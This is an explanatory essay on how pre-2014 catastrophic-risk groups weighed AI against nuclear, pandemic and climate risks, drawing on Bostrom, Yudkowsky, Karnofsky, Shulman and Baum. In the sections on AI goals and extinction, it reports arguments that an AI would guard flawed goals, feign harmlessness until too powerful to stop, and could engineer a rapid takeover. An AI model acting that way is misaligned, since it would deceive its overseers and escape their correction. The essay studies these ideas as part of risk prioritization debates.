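# AI or all risks: how early catastrophic-risk organizations set their priorities before 2014

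## Which organizations were these, and what did they mean by catastrophic risk?

Between about 2005 and 2013, several small organizations and one large grant-making fund set out to reduce the risk of disasters that could harm civilization as a whole. The risks they considered included nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and technologies that did not yet exist. They disagreed about where to direct additional money and researchers.

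The Singularity Institute, a research group renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, took the most definite position. Its staff argued for an AI-first priority, meaning that extra money and effort should go to reducing the danger from advanced artificial intelligence before other catastrophic risks. They reasoned that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual field) could wipe out humanity and that hardly anyone was working to prevent this. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Lifeboat Foundation and the Skoll Global Threats Fund considered a wider range of risks. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford supplied much of the vocabulary that both camps used.

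The camps were connected. Beard and Hobson (2024) recount in *An Anthology of Global Risk* that transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry humanity past its biological limits, first brought scattered worries about extinction into one field around the turn of the century. They feared uncontrolled progress in AI. Researchers with other concerns joined later, and Beard and Hobson think the field still gives AI and biotechnology an arguably disproportionate share of its attention. So a broad list drawn up in 2012 might be a deliberate departure from the AI-first view, and not just a continuation of older worries about nuclear weapons and disease.

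### Extinction or mass death

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the number of people at risk, and can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly the danger would hurt them. An endurable disaster leaves people able to recover or cope, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes futures in which people survive but never regain what they lost.

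He acknowledged that this demanding standard excludes moderate global warming, a severe worldwide recession, and even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. It also excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, which he considered "extremely horrible" but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A badly programmed superintelligence would meet the standard, as would an all-out war between the United States and Russia, which might destroy the species or its civilization.

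"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays by specialists on different dangers, used it for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They counted a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, even if some region escaped unharmed, but not one that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately left the definition vague between those points. By this standard, there have been many global catastrophes, including the Spanish flu and both world wars, and existential risks are an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks.

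The choice between these thresholds strongly affects which risks look important. At a threshold of ten million deaths, a regional nuclear war between populous countries could plausibly qualify, and a bad influenza pandemic certainly does. Climate change also qualifies, but only over a long time horizon, because Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no significant risk of global catastrophe from greenhouse gases within several decades. Their concern was with the effects many decades or even centuries ahead. AI is one of a dozen risks on such a list, and among the hardest to document.

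Fewer risks qualify if catastrophe means only extinction or permanent ruin, and AI is then one of three or four leading candidates. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that natural hazards are unlikely to end humanity within a century, since the species has already survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He thought most of the biggest existential risks were tied to future technology, and he named advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and machine intelligence.

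The existential threshold alone does not make AI the top priority. In 2002 Bostrom roughly ranked the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear holocaust second, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just ahead of a genetically engineered pathogen. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, but it shows that someone could fully accept the existential threshold and still put nuclear war above AI. Putting AI first also requires claims about probability, neglectedness (how little money and effort a problem receives for its size) and tractability (how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce it).

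The usual argument for the higher bar comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the extinction of humanity prevents all future generations from existing. In 2013, Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could yet live lives of normal length if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. That is ten times as many as would be saved by preventing with certainty a disaster that would have killed ten million people and had no lasting effects.

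This reasoning depends on the phrase "left no lasting mark," which GCRI's founders disputed. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) objected that Parfit's comparison assumes the surviving one per cent would soon rebuild. If they did not, the 99 per cent war could be nearly as bad as extinction. They also objected to Bostrom's remark that the world wars and the Spanish flu barely register on a graph of world population, because such a graph cannot show whether those events changed the long run. Bostrom's 2013 scheme does list "unrecovered collapse" among the existential catastrophes. But he expected civilization to be rebuilt eventually even after a total collapse, and wanted anyone who doubted it to explain why recovery would fail. The dispute about definitions therefore rests on a factual question about how well survivors would cope, and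 there has been no worldwide collapse from which to answer it. Someone pessimistic about recovery can accept Bostrom's own definition and still put nuclear war, and perhaps climate change, back near the top.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the 2002 threshold on moral grounds, calling it "unnecessarily high" because it treats mass suffering short of extinction as a lesser class of event.

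People used the terms loosely. Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, told the charity evaluator GiveWell in October 2013 that "existential risk" had two common meanings, one limited to human extinction and the other closer to Bostrom's (GiveWell, *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013*, 2013). He added that many people used "global catastrophic risk" to mean much the same as the broader of the two, while others stretched it to cover events like the Second World War. In its own overview of the field, GiveWell (2014) used "global catastrophic risk" more strictly, only for events bad enough to alter humanity's very long-term trajectory. An organization with "catastrophic" in its name might therefore have been using either threshold.

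### The organizations

The six organizations differed in type as well as outlook. The table's dates for GCRI and the Cambridge centre come from Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, and its date for the Oxford institute comes from *Existential risk*, an Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry.

| Organization | Founded | Founders | Type of body | Stated risks |
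|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013) | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Independent research nonprofit | Advanced AI |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Research institute at the University of Oxford | Existential risks in general, especially from future technology |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | Independent nonprofit think tank | All global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, climate change and pandemics |
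| Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and others | Research centre at the University of Cambridge | Existential risks in general |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Early 2000s | Eric Klien | Nonprofit | A long list of risks, AI included |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | 2009 | Jeff Skoll | Grant-making fund | Five threats, among them climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics; AI is not one |

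Most of these organizations were tiny. GiveWell put the combined budgets of the groups working on catastrophic risk in general at a few million dollars a year, and judged the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI the largest, at about $1.1 million each. Those two figures are not quite comparable. Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Oxford institute, supplied its figure in September 2013. It includes the university's overhead charges and covered the equivalent of twelve full-time staff. MIRI's figure comes from its 2012 tax return. The Skoll fund was much larger, making roughly $10 million in grants in 2011, most of them for climate change.

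Among the specialist groups, the one organization devoted wholly to AI had about as much money as the best-funded generalist institute. The Skoll fund gave away about nine times that amount in a single year.

### What "all-hazards" means

The term "all-hazards" comes from emergency management. Officials who plan for floods, earthquakes and epidemics find that different disasters often call for similar responses, so preparing for them together costs less and works better than writing a separate plan for each. Rumtin Sepasspour, a former Australian government policy adviser, applied this approach to global catastrophic risk in a 2023 report. GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, the institute's introduction to the report, claims that the report was the first to do so.

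"All-hazards" is a label applied in hindsight to the years before 2014. At the time, Baum spoke of "crosscutting" work, and GiveWell of groups that addressed catastrophic risks "as a whole". An all-hazards mandate here means a commitment to work on any risk that could cause a global catastrophe. A group with such a mandate may still spend most of its time on one danger, provided that it is ready to shift to others.

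The mandate also differs from a cross-cutting measure, a precaution that helps against several catastrophes at once. Baum's examples, in GiveWell's notes, included larger grain stores, bunkers and goodwill between nations. Someone convinced that AI is the top priority could favour all of these. Conversely, Baum described cross-cutting research as work on strategic questions, such as which risks deserve the resources, and someone doing that research might well conclude that AI does. The emergency planner's reasoning also applies better to some risks than to others. Grain stores would feed people after a nuclear war or a volcanic winter, but they would be little use against a superintelligence that killed everyone.

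### Statements, spending and output

Three kinds of evidence bear on how an organization ranked AI against other dangers, and each can mislead.

People give their reasons only in statements, such as mission pages, interviews and papers, and they tailor those statements to an audience. When Baum discussed how to interest the American military research agency DARPA in AI safety, GiveWell recorded his warning that the risk was speculative and that the Department of Defense might prefer more tangible goals. This is partly a judgment about AI and partly about the military, and the notes do not separate the two.

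Spending is harder to fake, since money spent on one risk cannot be spent on another, but it reflects donors' priorities as well as the organization's own. Shulman told GiveWell that academic grants often required the Oxford institute to shift its work away from its core agenda and towards the funders' interests. In the autumn of 2013, the Cambridge centre had one employee, shared with Oxford, and was still applying for grants. It had almost no money to allocate, so its accounts for that period could reveal almost nothing about its priorities.

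Output means the papers, workshops and programs that a group produced. Chapter counts are an imperfect ranking of risks because they reflect the available literature as well as the editors' judgment, which puts a young subject like AI at a disadvantage. The collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited gives AI one of its thirteen chapters on particular risks and nuclear weapons two, but the editors admitted that their selection leaned towards smaller risks that scientists had studied more.

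It is also hard to tell from a budget why an organization left AI off its list. Its people may have weighed the argument about AI risk and found it weak, or they may never have come across it. They may also have accepted much of the argument but preferred other work because they lacked expertise or a willing donor.

Baum already knew the case for AI risk when he co-founded GCRI with a broad mandate in 2011. Two years earlier, in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2009), he had gone through the Bostrom and Cirkovic collection chapter by chapter. He summarized Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, which holds that AI might either destroy humanity or, if its makers got it right, protect humanity from every other catastrophe. Baum found the risk very difficult to assess, but he was "particularly glad" to see AI and nanotechnology included and wrote that people might ignore such risks at their peril.

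An organization that left AI off its list of risks may still have considered it. GiveWell's overview listed seven risks that its staff had already investigated separately, from volcanic eruptions to antibiotic resistance, and AI was not among them. Yet GiveWell named intelligent machines as a conceivable threat on the same page, and its staff had just interviewed Shulman and Baum. The Skoll fund's five threats did not include AI either, but it would take a memo, a grant application or a participant's recollection to show whether anyone there had considered it.

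## What was the case for putting AI ahead of nuclear, biological and climate risks?

The main published argument for putting AI first was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", the chapter Baum summarized in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote it for Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) set out the Institute's case in a few pages.

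Those who put AI first argued that an AI able to improve AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence. They thought most of the goals such a machine might have would lead it to destroy humanity, leaving no survivors to recover. They also argued that a superintelligence with the right goals could help against every other danger, and that a little extra money might achieve a great deal because hardly anyone was working on the problem. Bostrom did not make this whole argument in his 2002 and 2013 papers, but he gave the reason for caring so much about the difference between extinction and a disaster that leaves survivors.

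Holden Karnofsky, a possible donor, made one of the most detailed criticisms. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, whose readers kept asking it to assess the Institute. In a GiveWell (2010) blog post, he wrote that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors, but meant to learn more and might change his mind. In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length on the discussion site Less Wrong why GiveWell still would not recommend it. He thought reducing existential risk was a fairly promising cause for philanthropy, but he disagreed with the claims about AI and with the Institute's plan for dealing with it.

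### An intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that an AI could improve itself, and that each gain in ability would make it better at finding the next one. It could do this by rewriting the code it thinks with, whereas people learn and practise with brains much like those of 10,000 years ago.

Many people doubted this because AI research had moved so slowly. Yudkowsky responded with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. If k is below 1, any burst of fission dies away. The team piled up graphite and uranium layer by layer until k passed 1, and at k = 1.0006 the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement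 led to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the process would die out after about 1,700 improvements, while at 1.0006 it would keep growing.

The comparison shows how slow research could produce a machine that improves quickly, but it is not evidence about the value of k for AI. That value might never reach 1, or it might fall back once the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged the problem of diminishing returns but still expected fast growth, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. Yudkowsky also drew on human evolution. People have about three times as much brain as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, and he took this as a sign that a modest difference in the brain can make an enormous difference in what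 a species achieves.

Karnofsky wrote that the idea of a self-improving algorithm sounded powerful but had not led to many explosions in software so far. He also expected the relevant kind of self-improvement to arrive with strong general AI or after it, when people would already have very capable software to help them. GiveWell's later review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), pointed out that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the world's top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. This is decent evidence against a sudden leap past human ability, although people made those improvements rather than the programs themselves.

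Nobody could calculate how likely a sudden jump in AI was. Yudkowsky considered it the most probable outcome, but he admitted that he had no confirmed theory for working out the odds. He fell back on an engineering rule that an AI that stays safe through a sudden jump should also stay safe through a slow climb, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars, while the reverse is not true. This is a good reason for AI designers to plan for a sudden jump, but a much weaker reason for a donor to choose AI over nuclear weapons, because the donor needs some idea of how likely the jump is.

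The timing was just as uncertain. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they could not be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but could not rule it out either, whereas nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens already existed. Even Bostrom, in EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, named nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social or economic collapse as the catastrophes that ranked high in the near to medium term. The Institute answered that a distant danger could still need early work. Yudkowsky thought that laying the foundations for a safe design would take years, that the work had to be finished before anyone built a general AI, and that there might be no clear warning beforehand.

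### Goals that would kill us

Yudkowsky expected machines to be indifferent to people rather than hateful, and thought that indifference would be enough to endanger them. People need energy and materials to live, and a superintelligence could find other uses for both. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of an AI that harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy to further its own goals.

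Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the same chapter, asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human inside one tiny circle. He argued that an AI could come from almost anywhere else on the map, so nobody should assume it would share human concerns.

Yudkowsky argued that engineers who tried to build a kind AI could still fail. His example was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognize happiness in human faces and voices, and then make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with this goal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. While the machine was still weak, it could produce smiles only by doing what its makers wanted, so they would think the design worked. He compared this to a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot tanks. The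 network had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Hibbard objected that the tank story did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, and described a design in which people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's recognition of happiness.

An AI with bad goals would probably not correct them itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he does not want people to die. In the same way, an AI would normally protect the goals it already had, even bad ones, and might pretend to be harmless until it was too powerful to stop.

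This shows that a well-meant goal could be fatal, but not how often the goals that engineers would actually choose, test and revise would be. The claim about "most goals" is about the full range of possible goals.

Karnofsky also objected to this step because he thought the Institute had ignored the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide. An agent would calculate the best route in the same way and then drive the car. In most software, calculating a result is separate from acting on it, so programmers can have the program display the result and do nothing more. Karnofsky believed this could also be true of a superintelligence. Such a tool would have no goal and therefore no motive to deceive anyone. It might also work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the Institute's earlier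 research on the question redundant.

Karnofsky complained that the Institute had published practically nothing on this. Supporters had referred him to a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon as the clearest current statement of its position. Muehlhauser and Salamon mentioned an "Oracle AI" that would only answer questions, and warned that it had its own dangers, but he read them as otherwise assuming that a superintelligence would be an agent.

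Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft of the critique, replied that the point about tools was mistaken but that the Institute had never answered it in clear writing. Commenters on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave other answers. One argued that the mathematics of a safe tool would be nearly as hard to get right as the mathematics of a safe agent. Another pointed out that people who followed a long and complicated plan without understanding it could end up carrying out the machine's takeover for it. A systems administrator said he habitually wrote programs that answered a question and, once he trusted the answers, let them act by themselves because that saved him work.

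The administrator's reply is the hardest to dismiss, since it rests on what people already do with software. Karnofsky had partly foreseen it. He accepted that rivals might rush to build agents to gain power, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would apply a theory of safe goals. In that case, he thought, the right response would be security measures to keep people from launching dangerous agents. By this point the two sides disagreed less about whether AI was dangerous than about what a donor should pay for.

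### Extinction with no survivors

The case for putting AI first required that AI could do something worse than cause a large accident. Yudkowsky granted that a hostile AI with the abilities of a human genius would be about as threatening as a hostile human genius, so this part of the case depends heavily on the intelligence explosion. He calculated that the laws of physics would allow a brain a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined such a mind designing proteins, finding a laboratory to make them and somebody to mix them, and using the result to build molecular machinery, all within about a week. He stressed that this was only a path he had thought of. A real superintelligence might find a better one, and people would have no time to respond.

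In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, Shulman, an Oxford research associate, judged AI to be a larger existential risk than other catastrophes because those would probably leave survivors. He thought even a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction or permanent collapse. He added that a nuclear winter becomes less deadly with time and people can recover from it, whereas an AI that had turned against them would grow more capable.

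Shulman treated climate change similarly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had found it very improbable that warming would kill everyone directly, for example by making Earth like Venus. Less severe warming might still combine with other problems to bring down civilization. He mentioned the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that very low estimates of the probability of climate disaster often come from strong assumptions in the models, and that the probability of severe damage should be higher.

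Weitzman's caution also applies to Shulman's comparison. Shulman gave no figure for the chance of recovery after a nuclear war and cited no study of it, and Baum and Barrett later questioned whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom had argued in 2013 that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. That argument supports including nuclear collapse and extreme climate change equally as well as AI.

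### What the 2008 conference thought

The closest thing to numbers came from a conference on global catastrophic risk that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked the participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
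|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%.

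The participants' median estimates gave little reason to put AI first except at the extinction threshold. AI ranks second from last for a million deaths, below even nuclear terrorism, but ties for first with nanotechnology weapons for extinction. The participants seem to have shared Shulman's view about survivors, because their median for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Between the same two thresholds, the median for nuclear war dropped from 10% to 1%, and the median for a natural pandemic fell a hundredfold.

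Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the survey results with caution. They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians, since some participants may have left a blank to mean zero. They did not state how many people took part. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most, and Shulman noted a similar bias in published predictions, because people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it. Climate change was not on the list, though several participants wrote it in as a significant risk. The survey therefore gives no support for ranking AI above climate change, and for the other risks it mainly records what one group of interested people believed.

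The participants did not agree on a remedy either. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least smaller arsenals. Some advised against funding new technologies such as AI, while others wanted crash programs to put them in the right hands.

### Help against every other risk

Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI in the survey, so the probability of extinction could not by itself explain why AI should come first. Yudkowsky separately argued that people should face AI before nanotechnology. He wrote that "a success on Friendly AI", meaning AI with reliably benevolent goals, "should help solve nearly any other problem". If people built Friendly AI first, they could use it to help with nanotechnology. If they survived nanotechnology first, they would still have to face AI, and cheap, immensely powerful computers would make a careless design easier to build. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same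 claim about AI's potential to help with disease and long-term nuclear risks.

He also thought AI was a problem a small group could solve. Persuading every country to give up a technology is close to impossible, because one defector can ruin the plan. Changing the policy of a majority takes decades of campaigning. A technical project needs only talent and money, and Yudkowsky considered it vastly easier to raise $100 million than to bring about global political change. If the first superintelligence were strong enough to stop all later ones, one team that built it correctly could protect everyone. He acknowledged that this team would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

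Karnofsky thought such an attempt would almost certainly fail. He imagined that the Institute had designed what it believed to be a Friendly AI, backed by an apparently airtight argument checked by a hundred of the world's best-qualified people. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched it on. He reasoned that complex plans usually go wrong when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and that a small error in this one would be fatal. He quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor, who had pointed out that cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that systems are secure, and still discover that a proof was wrong or had proved the wrong thing.

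Yudkowsky's chapter had tried to answer this kind of doubt. Computer engineers already guide software through formal proofs that chips with 155 million transistors work correctly, and he hoped an AI could check changes to its own code as rigorously. Engineers can state precisely what a chip should do, but nobody had a comparable statement of what people value. Yudkowsky and colleagues described human values as extremely complicated and hard to see by introspection. Yudkowsky conceded that Friendly AI might be beyond human ability, but he thought it more likely that the problem was solvable and that nobody would get around to solving it in time.

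If Karnofsky's estimate was roughly right, there was little reason to count on a Friendly AI to help against every other risk. But AI itself would be even more dangerous than the Institute claimed, because careful builders would fail as well as careless ones. His objection is a much stronger argument against trying to build a Friendly AI than against worrying about AI.

The promise also applied only to dangers that arose after a superintelligence was built, a limit the Institute did not dwell on. A superintelligence built in 2060 could do nothing about a nuclear war or a pandemic in 2030. The nearer a danger was, the less reason this part of the argument gave for ranking it below AI.

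### How much difference neglect makes

Almost nobody was working on catastrophic risk from AI, and the Institute's own budget was tiny. Yudkowsky reported in his 2006 draft that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. In the published chapter, he noted that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, did not mention safety at all. He knew of one clear exception among textbooks, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who called for more research on the risks.

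Other risks already received far more money than AI. Shulman told GiveWell that governments spend billions of dollars a year on nuclear weapons risks and will resort to sanctions or war to stop the weapons from spreading. He therefore thought that additional money for nuclear risks might have diminishing returns. In 2006, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins started a $200 million fund to invest in biodefence and pandemic prevention.

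To see the size of this effect, suppose AI carries a 5% risk of extinction and receives $1 million a year, while nuclear war carries a 1% risk and receives $1 billion. Suppose also that each doubling of spending on either problem removes a tenth of its present risk. The percentages match the 2008 medians, but the spending figures are only round numbers and the effect of a doubling is invented.

An extra $1 million doubles AI spending, which removes a tenth of the 5% risk, or 0.5 percentage points. The same sum raises nuclear spending from $1,000 million to $1,001 million, which is log₂(1.001), or about 0.00144, of a doubling. That removes 0.00144 × 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.000144 percentage points. Dividing 0.5 by 0.000144 gives roughly 3,500, so the extra money reduces risk about 3,500 times as much when it is spent on AI.

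Only a factor of five in AI's advantage comes from its being the likelier cause of extinction, and the remaining factor of nearly 700 comes from the gap in spending. On these assumptions, the risk from AI would have to be as low as about 1 in 70,000 for the two causes to rank equally. The advantage would shrink as spending on AI risk grew, to about 480 times at $10 million a year, 50 times at $100 million and five times at $1 billion.

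This calculation leaves out the value of future generations, because extinction is equally bad whichever way it happens. A donor could therefore accept the result while distrusting Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the Institute's supporters he had met instead relied mainly on the claim that, given what was at stake, even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. For a time he thought his main disagreement with them was over "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. He had rejected the argument in 2012, when he noted that prominent people at the Institute seemed to reject it too.

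The weak point of the invented example is its assumption that doubling spending does equal good in both fields. People had spent decades learning what helps against nuclear war, and Shulman warned that some nuclear policies could still backfire. For AI, nobody knew whether any available research would help. If doubling the AI budget removed one part in 35,000 of the risk instead of one part in ten, the advantage would disappear. In an exchange GiveWell (2011) recorded, Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the Institute, said he would like to see "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. He admitted that such tools were hard to value so far ahead of any need for them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

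Karnofsky went further and wrote that the Institute's arguments, if accepted, could raise the risk of an AI catastrophe by encouraging people to build agents and neglect tools. In that case, the field's neglectedness would not count in the Institute's favor, because early money in a tiny field can do unusually large harm as well as good.

Karnofsky also doubted the organization and saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to the task. Its work was also unfocused. When GiveWell (2011) asked for a list of everything the Institute was doing, the first item was Michael Vassar's plan to assemble a panel of well-known experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet and nutrition. Muehlhauser largely conceded the point about past competence. He wrote in the comments that when he became executive director and telephoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever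 asked them for advice. He also listed the reforms under way, and Karnofsky counted this openness in the Institute's favour. But Karnofsky still thought that withholding money would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving more.

Karnofsky and Shulman could therefore agree that extinction deserved special weight and still give a donor different advice, because Shulman compared the size of the risks, while Karnofsky's doubts were mostly about whether anyone knew how to reduce the risk from AI. By August 2015 GiveWell's staff had moved closer to Shulman's view. They were still unsure whether advanced AI would act as an agent, how quickly it would pass human ability and when it would arrive. But they had looked for serious arguments against preparing and found most of them unconvincing. They concluded that a plausible danger with such high stakes was worth preparing for.

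## What was the case for working on all the risks together?

Seth Baum and his colleagues at GCRI proposed studying and reducing catastrophic risks together. They argued that one disaster can cause or worsen another, so a plan made for only one of them may go wrong. They wanted to rank possible actions rather than risks, because a small risk may be cheap to reduce. They favoured precautions, such as food stores, that would help in many different disasters. They also thought that nobody could yet rank the risks reliably, so comparing them was useful work in itself.

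All of this is compatible with taking AI seriously, as Baum did. A donor has to decide whether any of it is a reason to spend the next million dollars on something other than AI.

### Disasters that set off other disasters

In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) worked through the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a form of geoengineering that might cost as little as several billion dollars a year. The particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them, while carbon dioxide may go on building up. If the spraying stopped, temperatures would climb back towards where they would have been without it. In computer simulations, they rose by around 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper was published.

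A functioning government would have good reason to keep spraying, so Baum and colleagues asked what would happen if a pandemic or a nuclear war left no one able to continue. They imagined survivors in isolated farming regions that did not trade with each other and were running out of fuel and fertilizer. People fed themselves without machinery for most of history, so these survivors probably could too if the climate were stable. If it warmed rapidly, the best crop for a region could change every few years, and without scientists to advise them, the survivors might not know what to plant. Food supplies could then fail worldwide, killing people who had survived the first disaster. Baum and colleagues presented this as an exploratory sketch. They thought the survivors might also adapt and rebuild, but they could not rule out extinction.

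This possibility affects whether anyone should start spraying at all. Baum and colleagues took the goal to be minimizing the chance of permanent destruction, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of advanced technological civilization. Without geoengineering, either climate change or some other catastrophe could bring that about. With geoengineering, the possible causes are the side effects of the spraying, a halt for political reasons, and a halt that follows another catastrophe. They treated the risk from side effects as close to zero, and did the same for a political halt because the incentive to continue would be so strong. Catastrophes that would be fatal with or without geoengineering cancel out. The result is roughly:

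benefit of geoengineering ≈ P(climate change alone destroys civilization) − P(a double catastrophe destroys it when the first disaster alone would not have)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that climate change alone has a 0.5% chance of permanently destroying civilization and that geoengineering would remove this risk. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a collapse that stops the spraying but that people could otherwise recover from, and that the rebound in temperature would prevent recovery in a fifth of such cases. The risk of the double catastrophe is then 5% × 0.2 = 1%, so geoengineering raises the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points. If the chance of such a collapse is only 1%, the risk of the double catastrophe is 0.2%, and geoengineering lowers the overall risk by 0.3 points. The climate is the same in both cases, so a climate specialist who ignored nuclear war and pandemics could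 not tell whether geoengineering would raise or lower the risk.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, thought earlier writers had greatly overestimated the likelihood of such an interruption. About 92% of the particles would remain after a month, and more than half after eight months, so other countries would have time to restart the spraying. Parker and Irvine calculated that China or the United States could pay for the whole program with less than 1% of its output even after losing 70% of its economy. The Second World War, by comparison, cut European output by 21%. If several countries kept spare equipment, only a catastrophe without precedent in modern history could force a halt.

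This removes many of the ways the spraying might stop, but not the one described by Baum and colleagues, who had already assumed that a broad international program would survive anything on the scale of the world wars. Parker and Irvine agreed that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could end the spraying, and that the rebound could conceivably turn a disaster into an extinction. They added that farming and health care would break down too, so geoengineering is only one of several systems whose failure would make a catastrophe worse. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), a paper partly from the Cambridge centre, also found little reason to expect geoengineering to set off other catastrophes, and more reason to worry that interrupting it would make them deadlier.

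Most combinations of disasters deserve much less attention. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, left combinations out of his analysis because there are so many and each is very unlikely if the disasters are independent. Two independent disasters with a 1% chance each have only a 0.01% chance of both happening. If one has a 50% chance of causing the other, the chance of both is at least 0.5%, which is 50 times as high. In the geoengineering scenario, the collapse causes the warming, so Beckstead's reason for leaving out combinations does not apply.

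Interactions between the risks are a good reason to study them together, but they do not show that a donor should spread money across them. Someone who traced all the connections might still conclude that AI should come first. AI also interacts with other dangers. Baum (2015), answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentioned the physicist Max Tegmark's concern that AI could affect the risk of nuclear war if militaries used it in nuclear command and control. Yudkowsky's argument for facing AI before nanotechnology was also a claim about how one risk affects another.

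### Ranking actions instead of risks

On the same forum, a reader asked Baum which risks concerned him most. He replied that he shied away from ranking them, partly because they are so entangled and partly because it is more useful to rank what people can do about them, since there may be better opportunities to reduce a smaller risk. He suggested that some astronomers should perhaps work on asteroids, even though an asteroid disaster is relatively unlikely.

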